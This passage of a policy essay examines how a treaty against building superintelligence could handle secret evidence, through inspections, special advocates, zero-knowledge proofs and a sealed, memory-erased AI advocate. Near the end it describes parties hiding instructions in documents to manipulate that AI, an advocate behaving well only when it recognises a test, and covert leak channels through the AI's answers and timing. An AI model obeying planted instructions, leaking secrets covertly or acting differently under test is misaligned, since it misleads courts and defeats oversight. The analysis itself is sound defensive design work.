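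*Article XII* of the website draft lets a single state use force if it has "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence. The state must publish its purpose and targets, at the start or as soon as security permits, but doesn't have to publish its evidence. The Council reviews the action afterwards. The paper has the same arrangement, so a state would need the Council's consensus to send inspectors but could use force without it. China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site, leaving the United States to choose between doing nothing and acting on its own secret evidence.

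The drafts do call force a last resort, to be used only after sanctions and other pressure except in an emergency. Scher and colleagues reply to such worries that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that explicit limits may prevent abuse. They set the short deadlines so that states would wait for a ruling before acting. But five days is little use to a government that does not know which building or month it has to explain. One added sentence could require the accuser to state the place, the dates and the approximate number of chips in its first message.

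### Inspection instead of disclosure

The challenge inspections in the drafts may help the accused more than a gist of the secret evidence would. Like the visit to the sealed hall, they can produce open evidence from a secret tip without the tip's owner revealing its source.

This has both helped and hurt Iran. An exile group named a workshop in Tehran. Iran renovated the building before inspectors took samples there in 2003, but they still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts. The agency compared them with parts from Pakistan and reported in 2005 that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles. Iran could answer this evidence because it knew exactly what the inspectors had found and where, but it never had that chance with the handwritten letter.

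Inspection can also show that a tip was wrong. In Iraq, UN inspectors visited sites that intelligence agencies had suggested and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them, but the American-led invasion still went ahead in 2003.

At an undeclared site, the inspectors might not need to prove that the data-centre firm had trained a model. Both drafts forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. A thousand chips in an undeclared building would be a violation however they were used, and inspectors could prove it by counting them. At a declared site the chips would be legal, and the argument would again be about how the firm had used them.

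Under the drafts, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search anyone who leaves, which would stop a firm from driving its chips away. The firm could still erase its logs or send a copy of the model abroad over the internet. The accused government has five days to explain, and a run on 10,000 chips could finish within that time. An accuser can skip that stage and request an inspection at once, but the Council must still agree.

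Each country can also receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If all 119 sites that the secret program flagged were in one country, inspectors would need six years to visit them. Because every challenge inspection requires credible information, the host learns from each visit that somebody has informed on it or spied on it. The enforcer could not hide these visits among hundreds of random ones.

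The challenge inspections in the drafts are modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. No state had requested one by 2025, so nobody knows how well they would work in a real dispute. The IAEA's equivalent, the special inspection, failed in North Korea. In February 1993 the agency's board viewed American satellite photographs in a closed meeting and backed a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

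War can make inspection impossible. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that IAEA inspectors were due at a newly declared enrichment plant in Isfahan the day Israeli and American strikes on Iran began in June 2025. They have never visited the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is. In November 2026, Iran told the agency it would not discuss renewed monitoring under threat of attack. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only plant inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr, and that the agency still cannot account for Iran's highly enriched uranium.

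Iran also complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. An accused state would have more reason to worry under the 2025 paper's proposal, because everything it told the agency would go straight to the United States and China, and either might use it to choose targets.

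When inspectors cannot get in, the enforcer can sometimes act without accusing anyone. Article VII of the website draft requires a state to switch off monitored chips whenever the agency cannot be confident of how someone is using them. The enforcer could justify this by pointing to a gap in its monitoring that everyone could see, without using secret evidence. But it could misuse the rule by citing such gaps as a pretext for shutting down sites that its informants had named. A court should ask whether the enforcer treats sites with the same gap alike, and should let a firm restart its chips as soon as it installs adequate monitoring.

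### Who could speak for an accused state

If inspection fails and the enforcer relies on secret intelligence, someone will have to challenge that intelligence on behalf of the accused state. The accused state's own lawyers are the obvious choice, but the state that owns the intelligence will almost certainly reject them. The United States, for example, would not show a Chinese government lawyer how it had found a hidden data centre in China.

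A former intelligence lawyer such as Crane would understand the material, but someone who still owes secrecy to one government cannot easily represent its rival. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which tried people accused of killing a former prime minister, had a better model. Its rules let a special counsel, separate from the accused's lawyers, examine confidential material on the accused's behalf.

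Advocates could be chosen the way the draft treaty chooses inspectors for a challenge inspection, where the accuser and the accused must both approve them from lists prepared in advance. Suppose neutral countries nominate 30 lawyers, and the United States and China may each strike out ten before any case begins. At least ten remain, and the accused state chooses one. Neither power could later remove an advocate for becoming too good at finding mistakes. Her own country would agree to prosecute her if she leaked.

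The owner could still refuse to show the advocate its best material. In August 1995 the American ambassador showed the Security Council aerial photographs of mass graves in Bosnia. According to Ripley, the United States held back sharper ones to protect its technology. A blurred photograph may show that a building exists, but the advocate might need the sharp one to see that its cooling fans were off. If the owner will not show her the sharp photograph, the court should decide the case without it.

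A guardian AI would collect its own evidence, so it could not blame the secrecy on whoever supplied it. It would also remove a check that rivalry between states now provides. When American intelligence agencies allege a violation at a Chinese site, China has its own records and spies, and other governments can compare the two accounts. If states came to rely on the AI for all their information about hidden chips, even an advocate who could read all its files would have nothing to compare them with.

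## Checking a hidden method without revealing it

Cryptography can settle some arguments about secret evidence without showing the evidence to anyone, so nobody has to find a lawyer whom Washington and Beijing both trust. Suppose the data-centre firm suspects that the enforcer decided to close its site and only then wrote a program to flag it. The enforcer can prove that it had the program in January and that the same program flagged the site using readings from March. The firm can check this proof without learning how the program works, although the proof will not show that the firm is guilty.

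### Sealed envelopes

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The enforcer gives a court a commitment to its program, which keeps the program hidden and prevents the enforcer from swapping it for another. When the enforcer reveals the program, everyone can check that it is the original.

In practice the envelope is a number, c, which the enforcer computes from its secret, m, and a large random number, r, using a public formula, c = COM(m, r). The enforcer publishes c and keeps m and r to itself. To open the envelope, it reveals m and r, and anyone can run the formula again to check that the result is c. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for the formula. The number c must reveal nothing about m, and the enforcer must have no feasible way to find a different secret that produces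 the same c.

The random number r is essential when the secret is easy to guess. Suppose a sensor records a site's power draw in whole kilowatts, from 0 to 5,000. If the enforcer published a digital fingerprint of each reading alone, a violator could fingerprint all 5,001 possible readings in less than a second and find the match. If the enforcer mixes in r, the violator would have to guess r as well.

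Some commitments allow arithmetic on numbers that stay hidden. In a scheme by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, the enforcer commits to a secret number m by picking a random number r and computing c = g^m × h^r, where g and h are public numbers. The commitment is the remainder after dividing c by a large prime. Multiplying two of these commitments adds the exponents, so the result is a commitment to the sum of the two secrets.

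Suppose the enforcer sealed an estimate of the firm's computing for each of the 720 hours from 2 to 31 March. The firm could multiply the 720 commitments together and ask the enforcer to open only the product. If the product opens to 1.04 × 10^24 operations, the total given in the gist, then the firm knows that this total is the sum of the hourly estimates without having seen any of them.

### Proving a statement and nothing else

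A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Bamberger and colleagues, including Goldwasser and Rebecca Wexler, explain it with a story adapted from the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A man claims he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. His friend lets him look at the tree, secretly pulls off a handful of needles, lets him look again and asks how many she took. If he can count them, he subtracts the second total from the first and gets the right answer, but if he is bluffing, he will almost certainly be wrong. She checks his answer by counting the needles in her hand, and she never learns how many are on the tree.

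One way to prove a statement about a computer program is to turn the statement into a colouring puzzle. The puzzle is a network of dots joined by lines. Each dot gets one of three colours, and no line may join two dots of the same colour. Mathematicians can construct the network so that it has a valid colouring only if the statement is true.

The enforcer, which knows a valid colouring, seals the colour of each dot in a separate envelope. The firm picks a line at random, and the enforcer opens the envelopes at its two ends. If the colours match, the enforcer has cheated. If they differ, the enforcer randomly swaps the three colours around, seals every dot again and lets the firm pick another line.

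Suppose the network has 100 lines and the enforcer has no valid colouring. At least one line must then join two dots of the same colour, so the firm has at least a 1 per cent chance of catching the enforcer in each round. After 1,000 rounds, the enforcer's chance of escaping is at most about one in 23,000. An honest enforcer reveals nothing about its colouring, because the firm sees only two different colours in random order, which it could have picked itself. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything she saw on her own, knowing only that the statement was true.

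The network for a real program would be enormous, so working systems use faster methods. Many put the whole proof into one message that anyone can check later.

Most of these systems rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve, which is a weakness if the prover is a guardian AI that is better at mathematics than any human. No commitment can protect both sides against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Pedersen's commitments would keep their contents hidden forever, but an AI that solved the underlying problem could open one to show any program it chose. Other commitments make such a swap impossible, but somebody may one day be able to read their contents. An appellant facing a guardian AI should insist on a commitment that the AI cannot change, even though violators might eventually read what it hides. The appellant should also refuse the short single-message proofs,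 because an AI could forge them if it solved the underlying problem.

### The firm's case, step by step

In January the enforcer finishes its program and sets the threshold score at which it will act. An independent laboratory tests the program and signs it. The enforcer then publishes a commitment to the program, the threshold and the signature.

Bamberger and colleagues propose a similar signature for forensic software. Their example is the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner used. The regulator had approved it without saying which changes would require a new approval, and apparently left the examiner's staff to decide. If the laboratory signs the exact file, the enforcer needs a new test after every bug fix. Signing a more general description would let the enforcer make small changes without a new test, but someone has to decide in advance what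 counts as small.

In March the sensor seals each reading as it records it and sends the sealed reading to a court registry, which timestamps it. In April the program flags the site. The enforcer closes the site and sends the firm a gist and a proof that the program sealed in January carries the laboratory's signature and gives this site's sealed March readings a score above the sealed threshold. The firm's engineers can write their own software to check the proof, because the checking method is public.

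If the proof is valid, the firm knows that the enforcer did not write the program after choosing its target, lower the threshold for this one site, or alter the readings after the registry stamped them. The firm does not have to trust the enforcer's officials, the judge, or the special advocate on any of these points.

The enforcer could also answer a complaint that it had singled the firm out. It could seal the scores of all 100,000 sites, then prove that 119 of them were above the threshold and that inspectors visited each of those 119. It could do this without naming the other 118 sites.

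An enforcer could still cheat by sealing many programs. If it seals 1,000 of them in January, and each independently flags one innocent site in 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will flag any particular innocent site. The enforcer could then truthfully prove that a program sealed in January flagged that site. The same trick works with a single program that uses random numbers, as many AI systems do, if the enforcer can run it 1,000 times and keep the result it wants. A treaty should therefore allow only one sealed program for each purpose and require any random numbers to come from a source the enforcer does not control.

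### Police software that can answer questions

*Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) applies these methods to real American criminal cases. Police had collected evidence with a modified version of a peer-to-peer program, which lets people copy files directly from each other's computers. The secret programs in *Budziak* and *Pirosko* were of this type. Budziak's lawyers wanted to know whether the FBI's version could have overridden his sharing settings, and whether it had downloaded complete files or only fragments.

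Bitan and colleagues show how police could add a zero-knowledge mechanism to such software. Police could then fully answer a defence expert's challenges, and the expert could independently verify the police's claims, while the software stayed hidden. The researchers built a proof of concept to show that the mechanism is technically feasible. In *SoK*, a review of research that combines computer science and law, Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025) write that the mechanism reconciles police secrecy with a defendant's constitutional right to see the evidence against him and assess its reliability.

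How much a proof helps depends on what the defendant wants to know. A proof could in principle show Budziak's expert that the sealed program had no instructions for changing another user's settings. It would help Jay Michaud, the defendant in the Playpen case, less. He wanted to know whether the FBI's hacking tool had left his computer open to others, and the answer depended partly on the other software on his computer, which the FBI had never sealed.

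The police must also add the mechanism before they collect the evidence. In *Budziak* the FBI did not have the source code, so it could not have added anything to the program afterwards. Bitan and colleagues also consider how the mechanism's existence might affect cases where it was not used. A judge could ask an agency why it had left the mechanism out, and be less willing to accept its claim of secrecy if it had no good answer.

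### Secret rules and secret orders

American tax officials already use a secret method to decide whom to audit, because people who knew the method could arrange their tax returns to avoid being chosen. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that a review board publish the tests that any program for selecting audits must pass. These could include running the program on sample cases to look for bias. Each taxpayer facing an audit would receive a proof that the decision came from a program that had passed the tests.

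Goldwasser and Sunoo Park proposed a similar approach to secret laws in 2017. A government agency would seal its secret rules and its records, then prove to the public that the records complied with the rules. An AI enforcer could do the same with its threshold for action. It has reason to hide the threshold because firms that knew it could keep their sites just below it.

The economist Yannai Gonczarowski and two computer scientists, Ran Canetti and Amos Fiat, extended the idea to auctions and bargaining in 2023. They showed how a seller can commit to hidden rules and prove that those rules give participants the right incentives. An enforcer might similarly prove that a firm would never do worse by declaring all its chips than by hiding some, while keeping secret how it scores firms that hide them.

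*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for secret surveillance orders in American courts. Judges, police and technology companies would publish cryptographic commitments to what they had done and prove that their actions were consistent with one another. The courts would then calculate national statistics by multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets without showing those secrets to each other. Frankle and colleagues found that their methods ran efficiently at the scale of the whole federal judiciary.

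Courts in 50 countries could use the same technique to publish how often they overturned the enforcer's closures, which would provide some of the missing evidence about the enforcer's accuracy. They would have to withhold very small totals, because a figure for a detection method that came up in only one appeal would reveal the result of that appeal.

### Comparing the firm's secrets with the enforcer's

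The firm has secrets too, including its maintenance log. Bamberger and colleagues describe how two companies could use multi-party computation to learn how many customers they have in common without either seeing the other's list. The firm and the enforcer could use the same method to compare the maintenance log with the enforcer's hourly estimates of how many chips were running.

The log shows half of the 1,000 chips off for ten days of maintenance, while the enforcer's estimates show all of them running throughout. The comparison would show that the two records disagree in 240 of the 720 hours. The firm would recognise 240 hours as the ten days of maintenance, look up what else was happening at the site and perhaps find that engineers had been testing the cooling plant. It could then infer that the enforcer's method relies on electricity use, even though nobody had told it so.

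If the firm could repeat the comparison, it could change the log entry for one hour at a time, see whether the total changed, and eventually learn all the enforcer's estimates. The court should therefore allow only one comparison, using a log that the firm sealed before it read the gist.

### False accusations against the enforcer

A system that protects the firm from a dishonest enforcer must also protect an honest enforcer from the firm. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll overlooked this in his 2015 doctoral thesis on accountable algorithms. In his protocol, an authority such as a tax office first seals its secret policy, y. Each taxpayer sends in her details, x, and the authority calculates a result, z = f(x, y). It sends her the result and posts to a public log a proof that the result follows from her details and the sealed policy. Nobody can edit the log, so a taxpayer can check that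 the authority applied the same policy to her as to everyone else.

According to *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018), Kroll's own analysis was informal and covered only how to hold the authority to account. Later researchers found that any taxpayer could falsely accuse the authority of cheating. The protocol kept no signed record of what she had sent, so she could submit one set of details and base her complaint on another.

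Künnemann and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle. One person sends a number to a judge and to a messenger, who should pass the same number on to the judge. If the judge receives two different numbers, she cannot tell whether the messenger changed the number or the sender sent two different ones. She can tell if the sender has to sign the number and the messenger has to pass on the signature.

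They repaired Kroll's protocol in a similar way. Each taxpayer seals and signs her own details, and that envelope goes into the public log. They designed two versions and used software to prove that both correctly identify who cheated. The proof took about two hours for one version and half an hour for the other.

Without such a fix, the data-centre firm could submit one maintenance log and then claim the enforcer had ignored a different one. A hostile state could organise hundreds of false complaints, and the public might stop believing the genuine ones.

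The repaired protocol still has gaps. The authority can stall by never finishing the process. If someone has tampered with the log, whoever judges the dispute may also need an independent way to check the result. When the policy is secret, only a person or machine that can apply it could do that check, so an enforcer using the protocol might still need a closed hearing.

### What a valid proof leaves open

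In the earlier example, the secret program flagged 119 sites, of which 100 were innocent. All 119 firms could receive valid proofs, because the program did give each of them a high score. A proof that the program ran correctly cannot show that a high score means an illegal training run. To show that, the enforcer would need error rates and independent tests.

A proof also cannot show whether the readings were accurate when the sensor sealed them. If an official set the sensor to read 10 per cent too high, the envelope will contain the wrong number. Bamberger and colleagues stress that any guarantee that hidden data belong to the case must come from outside the mathematics, for example from auditors, existing records or the threat of punishment for perjury. An inspector from a neutral country could check the sensor and seal its casing before the enforcer installed it.

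Committing to a program early also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the enforcer learns in February that its program misclassifies cooling plants as training runs. The sealed January version will keep producing valid proofs until a laboratory has tested its replacement. Bamberger and colleagues suggest building in alerts and chances to revisit a commitment when something unexpected happens. The enforcer should not be able to use these to change the program during a case unless the change helps the appellant.

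Proofs that are quick to produce could also encourage more secrecy. Blacking out documents by hand takes time, so officials sometimes release more than they need to. If a proof took seconds, the enforcer might offer one in place of a gist. But the firm would learn almost nothing from a proof about what it supposedly did, so a proof could not satisfy a right to core disclosure. A proof also addresses only the question that someone thought to ask, whereas an advocate reading the whole file may notice a problem that nobody suspected.

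### What a proof costs

Proofs about simple programs now take little computing power, but those about large AI models have been slow. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo presented zkLLM, which took just under 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a particular output. In 2025 zkPyTorch reported a time of about 150 seconds for each token, or fragment of a word, from a model with eight billion parameters. These times have probably fallen since.

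Even at 15 minutes each, the enforcer could produce proofs for all 119 flagged sites in 30 hours on one machine. Proofs for all 100,000 would take nearly three years, but the enforcer could seal every result and prove only those that somebody challenged. Proving a written explanation of 1,000 tokens would take 42 hours, at 150 seconds per token. If a guardian AI worked through a million tokens before closing a site, proving that it had done so would take almost five years.

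Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and sign a statement identifying the program that ran. The firm has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical control of the machine. In October 2025 researchers showed that an attacker with physical access could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An enforcer that kept the machine in its own building might be able to forge the signed statement.

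### A sealed AI advocate

A zero-knowledge proof works only for a question that a computer can answer by a fixed rule, such as whether a program's score is above 80. Deciding whether a cooling plant explains a month of readings takes judgement, and nobody knew in January that the question would come up. A capable AI could consider such a question inside a sealed machine. It would read the whole closed file, question the firm and give the court a few short answers. The court would then erase the AI's memory of the case.

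Researchers first proposed similar arrangements for business. A buyer needs to see information to know what it is worth, but may not pay once he has seen it. In 2024 Nasim Rahaman and colleagues built a simulated market in which AI agents inspected information for buyers and forgot whatever they did not buy. Inspection led to better results, but the researchers also found biases that made the agents behave irrationally.

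The next year Matthew Stephenson, Andrew Miller and colleagues modelled an inventor who has to reveal an idea to an investor who might steal it. Both sides send AI agents into secure hardware, and the idea leaves the hardware only if the agents agree on a price. The model allows for the agents' mistakes and limits the damage by capping how much they can spend.

Also in 2025, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued that AI models could perform private tasks that are too complex for today's cryptography. Both sides would have to trust the model, which would keep no memory between tasks and work under strict controls on what information could leave.

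A court could adapt these ideas to the data-centre firm's case. It would load the sealed machine with the readings, the enforcer's program and the test results. The firm would submit its maintenance log and answer the standard list of questions proposed earlier, including those about cooling. The AI would notice that the cooling tests coincided with the suspicious readings. It could then rerun the program without the plant's share of the electricity to see whether the score fell below the threshold. The judge would ask whether the firm's records offered a credible innocent explanation, and the AI would answer yes.

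Once a British special advocate has read the closed file, they need permission to ask the appellant a question. The sealed AI could work through the firm's answers without permission, because it cannot talk to anyone afterwards and the court controls everything that leaves the machine.

### How much the answers could leak

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If the AI gives 20 such answers in each of 1,000 appeals, it can reveal at most 20,000 bits, or about 2,500 letters, which is roughly a page of text. The limit holds even if all 1,000 appellants work together and the AI is trying to help them.

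Whether 20,000 bits is a small leak depends on the secret.

| Secret | Bits needed to reveal it | Appeals needed, at 20 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three engineers was the informant | 1.6 | 1 |
| Which of eight detection methods the enforcer used | 3 | 1 |
| Which one of 100,000 sites has a hidden sensor | 17 | 1 |
| Which 100 of 100,000 sites have hidden sensors | About 1,140 | 57 |
| A detection program made of a billion eight-bit numbers | 8 billion | 400 million |

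The limit protects a large AI model well, because violators could never copy the model from so little information. It does little to protect an informant, whom two answers could identify. A firm that could choose its own questions would ask about the informant, so the judge would have to approve every question.

Sending the answers only to the judge would help more. If the firm learned only whether it had won, 1,000 appeals would reveal at most 1,000 bits. But the judge would also have to give reasons, and these could reveal far more than the result.

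The AI's questions can also leak information. If it chooses each follow-up question from a menu of 1,024, each choice carries up to ten bits, so ten follow-ups could reveal 100 bits, five times as much as the 20 answers. Questions it wrote itself could reveal far more, which is another reason to use the standard list. For follow-ups, the AI could choose one of 16 prepared sets, which would reveal at most four bits. The machine should also send everything at fixed times, so that the firm cannot infer from a long pause that one of its answers was important.

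### Who builds it, and whose side it is on

If the enforcer builds the advocate, it could train the advocate to find nothing wrong. The court could test the advocate by mixing mock files that contain deliberate mistakes into the real cases. But the advocate, like the enforcer's program, might behave well only when it recognised a test.

Because so little can leave the machine, the court could let the appellant bring its own AI instead of a human lawyer. A Chinese government lawyer would remember American secrets when she went home, but an AI that could send only 20 bits to a judge, and that the court then erased, would be much less dangerous, even if it were loyal to Beijing. The United States would still want to know who guarded the machine. Guards from both countries could watch it in a neutral country, though the two governments would also need to agree on who made the chips.

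Either side might try to manipulate the AI by hiding instructions in the documents it reads, because language models sometimes obey them. The enforcer could hide an instruction to answer no in the closed file, and the firm could add a line to its maintenance log telling the AI to signal where the sensor is. The court could run the AI again on copies of the documents that another program had rewritten in plain language, and investigate if the answers changed.

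A court should also limit how the AI's answers can be used, much as Stephenson and colleagues cap an agent's spending. If the AI found a credible innocent explanation, a human advocate could examine it and argue it before the judge. Failure to find one should not count as evidence against the firm, because the AI may have missed it.

### Shared blind spots

An AI advocate may make the same mistakes as the enforcer's program. Suppose it normally catches 80 per cent of wrongful accusations. At that rate, it would clear 80 of the 100 innocent firms that the program flagged. But 50 of the 100 had new cooling plants, and an advocate that had learned from the same data as the program might also mistake cooling plants for training runs. It would then miss all 50 of those firms and ten of the others, leaving 60 innocent firms accused instead of 20.

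The court could use advocates from several developers. If three of them gave 20 answers each, the maximum leak would rise to 60 bits an appeal. They might also be less independent of one another than the court hoped, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

A guardian AI makes this problem worse. An advocate much less capable than the guardian might not be able to follow its reasoning, and the guardian might be able to construct a file that misleads it. A copy of the guardian could follow everything, but it would share all the guardian's blind spots and might share its goals. The weaker advocate could at least check simple facts, such as whether the dates in the file matched the firm's log. The guardian could be required to base each closure on such facts so that outsiders could check its decisions.

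### What the court loses by erasing it

Al-Libi's special advocate used what she had learned in an earlier case to argue for a wider document search. An AI that forgets each case could not do that. If it discovered in one appeal that a type of sensor read too high in cold weather, the AI in the next appeal would have to discover it again.

It could write such findings into a closed library that only judges and later advocates could read. The limit of 20 bits per appeal would still apply, but those bits could now concern any case in the library. The last of 1,000 appellants might learn nothing about its own case but learn the name of an informant in the first appellant's case. The library should therefore include findings about equipment and programs but leave out people and places.

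Erasing the AI also destroys the evidence of its mistakes. If the firm proves its innocence two years later, someone will want to know why the advocate missed the cooling plant. The machine could save an encrypted record of its work and divide the key among five judges from different countries, so any three could open it together. A state that feared for its informants might object, since three judges could read what the court had promised to erase.

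The court also cannot easily prove that it erased everything. Someone with access to the machine could have copied its memory before the court wiped it, and examining the machine afterward would not reveal the copy.
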